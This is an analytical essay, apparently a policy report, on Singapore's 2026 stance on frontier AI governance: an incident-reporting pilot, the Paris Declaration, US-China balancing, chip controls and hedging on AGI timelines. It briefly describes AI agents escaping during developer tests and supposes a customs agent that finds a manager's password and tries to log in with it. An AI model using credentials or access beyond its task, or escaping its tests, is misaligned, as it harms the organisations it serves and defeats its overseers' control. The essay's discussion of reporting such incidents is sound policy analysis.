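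CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026) reports Shanmugam as saying that the companies had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation". The Straits Times has reported that OpenAI backs Singapore's call for transparency about incidents, and that Anthropic has agreed to work with Singapore on evaluating models. These promises are useful, but the companies currently have reason to stay on good terms with governments. A harder test would be a breach that a company could keep secret at little risk, shortly before a big product launch.

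### How the incident-reporting pilot would work

On 28 October Norway and Finland held an online meeting for leaders on frontier AI safety, with 22 countries and the European Commission taking part. Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. He again used the example of aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes so that airlines elsewhere can avoid the same mistake.

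He observed that most of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. On 16 September, for instance, OpenAI had announced its own system for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" conduct. But governments and businesses use these models all day and encounter failures that developers may never hear about. Many of those failures do no damage, so existing reporting rules may not apply to them.

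Participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and what each report should contain. They would then look for a secure way to collect and exchange reports, and find out what works before considering anything larger. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) adds that Wong wanted small groups of interested countries from different regions to lead specific areas of work, building on existing efforts.

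Suppose a freight company in Singapore has an agent that fills in customs forms. The agent finds a manager's password in an old email and tries to log in to the customs website with it. The website blocks the attempt and nobody loses anything. Today, the company would probably just change the password. Under a pilot like Wong's, the company could report an attempted unauthorised access, stating which model the agent used, what its instructions were, and what stopped it. If a Norwegian retailer and a Kenyan bank reported similar attempts by agents built on the same model, the fault would seem to lie with the model rather than the freight company.

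The plan depends on companies admitting to embarrassing mistakes. Aviation regulators dealt with this problem partly by protecting people who report their own mistakes. American pilots, for example, can report an unintentional error confidentially to NASA and usually escape a penalty. Wong's proposed trial would be voluntary and would respect security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Those terms should make companies more willing to take part, but if "commercial sensitivities" include the name of the model, the freight company's report would lose most of its value to the Norwegian retailer.

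Users could not have reported the July break-in from the inside either, because it began in OpenAI's own tests. Shanmugam's request to developers would cover incidents like this, and Wong's pilot would cover failures that developers do not see. If enough companies cooperated, the two would give a government most of the information it would want.

After the meeting, Finland and Norway announced that interested countries would continue the work at expert level. In their joint statement, they gave no timetable and did not say they had agreed to the pilot, as EconoTimes noted. The pilot was Singapore's most detailed proposal of the autumn and one of its easiest to try, since two or three willing countries could begin without a treaty.

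### The Paris Declaration

A smaller group of countries signed a more detailed text in Paris on 9 November. The list accompanying the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine countries: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Singapore is not among them. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

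The list records who signed on one day and gives no reasons for absences, so it is not evidence that Singapore refused. Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the original Call are missing from it, including Germany, Australia and Spain. Singapore also has little obvious reason to object to the contents. The signatories want to align how they classify incidents and share information about them promptly, which is close to what Wong had proposed twelve days earlier. They mention the Call as one of the foundations of their work.

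The declaration asks more of developers than the Call does. They commit to disclose their models' known risks and to maintain ways of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use, which covers the stage at which the summer's agents escaped. The governments promise secure channels for employees who want to report dangers. The signatories include some of the companies that would have to carry out the declaration, but it provides no penalty for failing to do so.

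### How much changed

Singapore had talked about global AI rules for years. Wong said in December 2023 that governance should ideally be global, and Balakrishnan had called for international cooperation on AI at that year's UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore supports global AI norms*. In September 2025 Balakrishnan told the UN Security Council that people could use AI, like other powerful platforms, for good or ill (Balakrishnan, 2025, *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*). Two days later, Singapore's summary of his speech to the General Assembly emphasised preparing the UN to harness AI as "a force for good" (Balakrishnan, 2025, *Renewing Our Commitment to Multilateralism in an Era of Turbulence*).

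A year later, he was asking for limits on autonomous systems and perhaps a treaty to contain them. Wong had endorsed mandatory testing and capability thresholds, neither of which appears in his earlier speeches on AI. The autumn statements were also aimed at developers of frontier models, whereas Singapore's guidance is mostly for companies that use AI.

Singapore's calls were broadly similar to those of other governments. After a summer of break-ins, it would have been unusual for a government to keep to its 2025 language. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the 2026 General Assembly, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Turkey's president also asked for a common legal framework, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a multilateral one for managing AI risks.

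At home there is much less sign of a break.

| Subject | What ministers supported internationally | The position in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory tests and independent evaluation of frontier models | AI Verify and the agent framework recommend testing, but companies may decline |
| Capability thresholds | Extra safeguards, or a meeting of states, once a model crosses one | MDDI named none when an MP asked in July |
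| Incident reports | Shared reports of serious incidents, with near misses in Wong's pilot | Laws require reports of some cyber-attacks and data leaks, whatever caused them |
| Human control | AI must always remain under human control | The agent framework recommends human approval for high-risk actions |
| Pace of development | No general halt | Tax deductions, training and other help to adopt AI faster |

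The existing reporting laws are useful but were not designed for AI. Under the Cybersecurity Act, the owners of critical systems such as power and banking networks must report certain attacks. Companies must also tell the privacy regulator about serious leaks of personal data. Both duties would apply if an escaped agent broke into a Singaporean bank and copied customers' records, but neither would require the freight company to report its agent's failed attempt to log in to the customs website.

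The government could defend the difference between its foreign and domestic positions. Hardly any frontier developers work in Singapore, so a local law on how they test new models would bind almost nobody. If Singapore alone made testing a condition of sale, some developers might release their models there later. An international rule would bind developers abroad, and Singapore would benefit without building its own inspectorate.

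This is persuasive about developers but less so about users. Singapore does not need any foreign government's permission to require its banks and hospitals to report serious failures by their AI agents, including near misses. It would learn from the reports even if no other country joined in, and would have results to show the experts whom Finland and Norway are bringing together. A small compulsory scheme could also test Wong's idea better than a voluntary one, because careless companies are the least likely to volunteer.

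### A treaty without the leading powers

On the day of Wong's post, President Donald Trump repeated to the General Assembly his view that warnings about AI safety are a hoax, and said he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

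This is a serious problem for a convention. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the companies with the most capable models are American and Chinese. If neither country joined, the members would be agreeing to test frontier models that they do not build. The rules might even make things worse if careful countries lost business to careless ones. Neither the American nor the Chinese government would easily accept a rule that it thought would help the other. China is more favourable than the United States to a UN role, but Balakrishnan said that China had no intention of missing another industrial revolution, and he put the American lead at perhaps six months.

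Ministers gave several answers, some better than others. Balakrishnan welcomed Trump's talks on AI with President Xi Jinping, though he acknowledged concerns that the resulting guardrails were thin. "You need to start somewhere," he said. The talks help his case because they led to a narrow deal on AI incidents, which suggests that the United States objects more to global institutions than to cooperation in general. The deal also suggests that the two powers may prefer to settle matters between themselves, which is the outcome Singapore least wants.

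On 15 October he argued that a few powerful states and companies could not monopolise the rules, because even the superpowers depend on others for parts of the technology. He wanted a new compact between governments, technology companies and the wider world (Chee (2026), *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). He compared today's largest companies with the British and Dutch East India companies, which raised armies and governed territory, though he hoped the resemblance would go no further. Teo had made a related point in New York, saying that Singapore tries to stay connected to "diverse sources of technology" instead of relying on one ecosystem (AsiaOne's *Public good is Singapore's 'North Star' for its AI vision* (2026)). Interdependence gives other countries some leverage, but those that make chips or chipmaking machines have far more than those that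 mainly buy AI services.

Balakrishnan's best evidence was Singapore's chairing of a UN working group on digital security from 2021 to 2025, which he said proved that countries could still reach consensus in a fractured world. They did so while Russia was at war with Ukraine and relations between Washington and Beijing were poor. But the digital security norms are voluntary and each government polices its own conduct, so a convention with mandatory tests and verification would require much more of governments.

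He also cited the law of the sea as an example of a difficult but necessary negotiation. Tommy Koh, the diplomat who questioned Wong about graduates' jobs in 2025, presided over the end of those talks in 1982. The United States never ratified the convention, mainly because it would have restricted American companies mining the deep seabed. It still follows most of the rules on navigation, which benefit its navy and merchant ships. If it treats AI the same way, the United States might use common categories for reporting AI accidents without joining a treaty, but refuse any limit on how capable American models may become.

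## Why a small state hedges: four explanations tested

In autumn 2026 Singapore's ministers asked for human control of frontier AI, but they still had not said when they expected AGI. This is hedging, which means choosing words and policies that remain defensible whether AGI comes soon or late and whichever great power leads. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one can be true.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
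|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty: officials do not know when AGI will come, so they prefer measures that help either way | Language that changes with the evidence, and a stated point at which plans would change | Ministers saying less about AGI as AI improves |
| Dependence: the economy needs foreign AI companies and wide adoption, so alarm is costly | Ministers going quiet about danger when chips or investment are at stake | Ministers calling for tougher rules while access is in doubt |
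| Balancing: Singapore deals with both Washington and Beijing, and can host both on technical safety | A preference for subjects that both powers accept | Support for a plan that one power has publicly rejected |
| Convening: hosting gives a small state influence it could not get from building models | Governments or companies changing their plans after a meeting in Singapore | Meetings that produce documents but no decisions |

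### Uncertainty, with a worked example

Suppose AGI arrives either within five years or decades from now, and the government can choose from three policies. It could prepare for AGI now, for example by setting up an income scheme for a country that has lost most of its office jobs. It could ignore AGI and spend everything on helping companies use today's AI. Or it could take measures useful in both cases, such as better cyber defences, tests for AI agents and retraining.

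The figures in this table are invented. They give the net benefit to Singapore in billions of Singapore dollars.

| Policy | AGI within five years | AGI decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for AGI now | +10 | −2 |
| Ignore AGI | −5 | +3 |
| Take measures useful in both | +4 | +2 |

If *p* is the probability of early AGI, the expected benefits are:

- Prepare now: 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 2
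- Ignore AGI: −5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 8*p*
- Measures useful in both: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*

If the probability that AGI arrives is below 10%, the government's best option is to ignore it. Between 10% and 40%, the best option is to take measures that are useful whether or not AGI arrives. At 20%, for instance, these measures are worth S$2.4 billion, compared with S$1.4 billion for ignoring AGI and S$0.4 billion for preparing now. At 40%, the measures and preparing now are both worth S$2.8 billion, and above that, preparing now is best.

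At least on these figures, a minister who believed the laboratory leaders' forecasts of AGI by 2030 should not hedge. A minister who trusted the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast was 2047, would probably put the chance of AGI within five years well below 40%.

The 40% threshold also depends on how much preparation would achieve. If preparing were worth S$20 billion instead of S$10 billion if AGI arrived early, the government should switch at 20%. If it were worth only S$5 billion, because Singapore could do little about an AGI built by others, the government should switch at 80%. A small state may therefore have a better reason to hedge than the United States, even if both expect AGI at the same time.

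A government can also change policy later, which makes waiting more attractive than it appears in the table. But it has to notice that AGI is coming early enough to prepare. If preparations take three years and AGI is four years away, officials have one year to notice. A capability threshold would help them, but MDDI has not named one.

Analysts who write for countries in this position also avoid relying on a single forecast. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sets out four scenarios.

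The uncertainty explanation fits some of the record. Ministers spoke much more strongly about control after the break-ins of summer 2026, as people should when the evidence changes. The explanation fits the earlier period badly. In December 2023, Lawrence Wong forecast machines with human-level cognitive abilities, then dropped the subject while models kept improving. Uncertainty alone would not make him say less. He became prime minister after making the forecast, and a prime minister's forecasts can move investors and worry workers, so the change of job may explain more than any change of mind.

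### Chips, foreign companies and the cost of alarm

Singapore depends on other countries for frontier models and the advanced chips that run them. The Business Times' *AI has granted America vast new power* (2026) describes the American government as the gatekeeper to frontier models and most computing power. Zenobia Chan argues in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) that the region should care less about who builds the most capable model than about whether AI is locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible.

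On 16 November 2026 the United States announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, because it saw a higher-than-normal risk that the chips would end up in China. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Most go straight from the factory to another country. Wong thought Singapore could manage a fall in that trade. He was more concerned about the small share that local companies and data centres use.

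Teo was in San Francisco the next day, seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Ten days later, asked about reports that Nvidia had told partners to stop shipping servers to the region, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said that Singapore had not confirmed them and was working with the Americans on secure access to high-end chips (Lim, 2026, *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*).

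Investment is also at stake. Harjani (2025), in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, puts private investment in Singapore's AI sector at $7.27 billion between 2013 and 2024, the tenth-highest total in the world. The government also wants ordinary companies to adopt AI, and they may not if ministers keep telling them it could escape human control.

Teo has made a version of this argument but drew a different conclusion. She told a Fortune conference that nobody should restrict AI too much. She added that if AI caused harm and people became wary of it, the lost momentum would be hard to recover, according to Roy Choudhury. On that view, an accident would slow adoption more than a warning would, so a government that wants adoption has reason to talk about safety. It has less reason to talk about AGI, because a retailer choosing stock-control software can do nothing about AGI.

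What happened in November 2026 counts against the explanation that dependence keeps ministers quiet, because that is when they should have been quietest. On 23 November the United States moved to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that it suspected of helping Chinese customers get restricted Nvidia chips. Megaspeed's assets had grown from US$33 million in 2023 to US$3 billion in 2024 (AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia*, 2026). Hours later, at a press conference in Canberra with the Australian prime minister, Wong still called for stronger global rules on AI (Wong Pei Ting, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026).

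That is only weak evidence against the dependence explanation. Washington's complaint was about chips reaching China, and Singapore was helping to address it. CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, as saying on 1 December that he was "very impressed" by that cooperation. *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Washington saw Singapore as a benchmark, although it had just put the country on its list of diversion risks. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had also asked for a slowdown, so a minister who called for control of frontier models was no longer contradicting her suppliers.

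Dependence explains domestic policy better than it explains speeches abroad. In September 2025 the MP Poh Li San asked whether Singapore would set up a national AI task force to create solutions for industry and make a global impact. MDDI (2025) replied that AI was a general-purpose technology whose value depended on how people used it, and that the ministry did not presume a central body was best placed to promote such use. Five months later the opposition MP Gerald Giam asked whether a government-owned AI corporation might serve the public interest better than foreign companies (MDDI, 2026). Singapore has its own language model, SEA-LION, which handles Malay, Tamil and Bahasa Indonesia better than models trained mostly on English. It is useful in a regional call centre, but it would not replace a frontier model if the United States cut off access.

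### Dealing with both Washington and Beijing

On 19 November 2025 John Micklethwait, the editor-in-chief of Bloomberg News, asked Wong whether Singapore would eventually have to choose between China and America. Wong answered that "we do not have to choose, really" (Prime Minister's Office, *PM Lawrence Wong at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum Gala Dinner*, 2025). He said each power claims not to want a choice but hopes for a closer friendship. Singapore decides issue by issue in its own interest, he said, and sometimes its position happens to match one side's. He called South-East Asian countries "not so much non-aligned but multiple aligned", meaning they engage with all the main powers.

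The conversation was mostly about trade and security, and AI came up only because data centres need electricity. A year later Wong applied the same idea to technology. At the end of a visit to China, he said he wanted Singapore to be open to the best products from anywhere, citing self-driving cars as an example. Two Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, were already running commercial trials, and the American company Waymo planned to start a service in 2028. Wong accepted that some split might be unavoidable in sensitive, high-end technology (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*).

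Officials have done the same with rules. IMDA and a Chinese government research academy have compared their AI governance frameworks point by point, as Singapore had already done with the American risk framework. A company that sells a medical chatbot in both markets could then avoid repeating some compliance work.

Technical safety suits this policy because both powers can use the same research. If American and Chinese scientists agree on how to test whether an agent leaks data, both countries can use the method, whereas a chip can go to only one customer, and Washington cares a great deal which one. Wong's answer in Canberra shows how little room Singapore now has between the two powers. He said that Singapore does not enforce America's export controls but does not want companies to use it to get around them, and that it was working out a mechanism for America to do its own enforcement.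 This keeps the legal principle intact, but in practice it helps Washington more than Beijing.

The introduction to *Le dilemme de Singapour* (2026), an essay by the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, compares Singapore to Vienna or Helsinki in the Cold War, as neutral ground where the United States and China and their companies can meet. It warns that the Nvidia affair could force Singapore to choose between them. Harjani, a research fellow at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, similarly wrote in 2025 that staying open to both ecosystems would get harder as they walled themselves off from each other. Both powers also want partners, which somewhat offsets the pressure to choose. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes South-East Asia as a growing focus of their efforts to win them.

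The balancing explanation accounts well for the choice of technical safety as a subject, but less well for why ministers avoid the term AGI. The 2025 Consensus defined AGI in its glossary, and both American and Chinese scientists put their names to it, so the term evidently did not deter either group. This weakens a possible argument that ministers avoid the term because talk of near-term AGI makes AI sound like a prize only one power can win, which would make a neutral host's job harder.

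Singapore raised the idea of a UN convention days after President Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI, which a government that only wanted to avoid offence would not have done. Singapore could fairly say that it didn't take sides between Washington and Beijing on the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, since neither had signed it. But its position on the convention was closer to China's, which fits Wong's description of deciding issue by issue better than it fits strict neutrality.

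### What hosting can achieve

At the Bloomberg dinner, Micklethwait teased Wong about a new trade partnership whose members include Liechtenstein, Rwanda and Uruguay. Wong replied that "great things can start from small places." He pointed out that four tiny economies had signed a trade agreement that grew into the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and that the other members carried on when America pulled out.

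The precedent is encouraging but applies only partly to AI. Members of a trade agreement gain from trading with one another even if America stays out. Wong's incident-reporting pilot resembles such an agreement more than a treaty on frontier models would, because its members could benefit without the great powers.

Outsiders do give Singapore credit. At a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe cited the Singapore Consensus as a meaningful contribution from states that do not control where frontier AI comes from. The officials who ran the process called it "a significant international milestone" in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, though it was too early to know whether it was one.

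A sceptic could call all this branding: Singapore gets its name on a document, and the laboratories carry on as before. The best reply is that a good reputation makes people accept the next invitation, and that more of the important companies came in 2026, including four large Chinese ones. But attendance doesn't show influence, and there is no public example of a company delaying a release or a government changing a rule because of what happened in Singapore. The closest example is the companion report on agents, which cited Singapore's framework as good practice.

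Gideon Rachman goes further in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), arguing that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. If he is right, Singapore can host talks but cannot affect what the US and China decide. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* is more hopeful, and advises middle powers to deal directly with the technology companies and to keep trying to draw in both governments. Singapore has been doing both. Its ministers pressed the companies for transparency in October 2026, though so far they have won only non-binding promises.

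In 2027 Singapore takes over the chair of ASEAN, which Wong told Micklethwait has "pulling power as a convener". He also admitted that the group could never have negotiated a single trade deal with Washington, because its members are too different. An ASEAN agreement to report AI incidents in a common format would be a modest test of what convening can do.

### Tharman and the race to AGI

President Tharman has been much more open about AGI than the ministers. On 27 May 2025 he spoke at the opening gala of the Asia Tech x Singapore summit, the day before Teo presented the Consensus there. Tharman (2025), in *Governing AI*, said that the seven or eight leading companies were all racing to reach AGI first, and that speed was taking precedence over safety. He blamed their incentives rather than bad intentions. He argued that the world should not let them set the terms of the future, just as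 it should not let fossil fuel companies dictate climate strategy.

He took the idea of a slowdown seriously. If the world took thirty years instead of twenty to reach superintelligence and use it in as many sectors as possible, he thought the delay would be no great setback and would give governments time to agree on standards. He offered the twenty years as an illustration, not a forecast, but Wong and Teo had not given even an illustrative timeline. He still rejected a slowdown as unrealistic, because every sector and region needs different rules and somebody would always take advantage of the others' restraint.

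He described the danger more starkly than the ministers did, but his recommendations were close to government policy. He wanted rules for each sector, starting with healthcare, and more work on what he called "small AI" with clear social benefits. He also wanted coalitions of willing governments, scientists, companies and civil society groups, and praised the Singapore Consensus as an example. He differed from the ministers mainly in saying that it would be "plainly irresponsible" to wait and see how much harm the race did, which is hard to reconcile with Teo's preference for seeing how risks materialise before legislating.

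Singapore may have planned for its president to name the danger while ministers promote adoption. This would be convenient because the president does not run the government and his remarks do not commit it to anything. But there is no direct evidence of a plan, and the roles have not stayed fixed. Teo spoke of existential risk in 2023, Wong endorsed capability thresholds in 2026, and Balakrishnan gave the bluntest warnings about loss of control. The difference between their jobs and the president's is a simpler explanation. A minister who says that AGI is close will have to tell workers such as accountants what she plans to do about it, which a president does not have to do.

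Tharman's speech also counts against the strongest form of the dependence explanation. He criticised the leading companies at an industry event that the government uses to attract them, and they kept coming. He comes closest to the uncertainty explanation, saying that both the optimists and the pessimists about AI were very likely right and that a government should prepare for the good and the bad together.

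### Whether hedging leaves Singapore under-prepared

Harjani criticizes Singapore for having "assiduously avoided" the debate about superintelligence and concentrated on what it can deal with at the current state of the technology. He notes that some forecasts put superintelligence only a few years away, and says countries need to prepare in some form now, whatever they think of the odds. He doubts that light-touch rules will be enough even for nearer problems, such as deliberate attacks that fool a self-driving car or a face-recognition lock.

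The government has a reasonable answer on security. Since he wrote, it has worked on cyber defences and AI agents, and that work addresses some of those attacks and would also help against a far more capable system. Its ministers have also joined the debate about how to control advanced AI, though not the one about when it will arrive.

It has a weaker answer on jobs. Harjani cites DBS, Singapore's largest bank. In February 2025, DBS said it would cut about 4,000 temporary and contract roles over three years as it adopted AI, and that it expected to create about 1,000 AI-related ones. Retraining would not be enough if AGI did most office work.

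Preparing for that doesn't require spending billions now. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a detailed plan for early AGI costs S$5 million and would save S$1 billion if AGI came within five years. The plan would be worth writing if the chance of that were above 0.5%. Almost nobody who follows the subject would put it lower, so uncertainty about the date may justify postponing an expensive programme, but it doesn't justify having no plan. The government may already have one. If so, its dependence on AI adoption would give it a motive to keep quiet, because a published plan for mass unemployment would be hard to explain to the workers it is asking to embrace AI.
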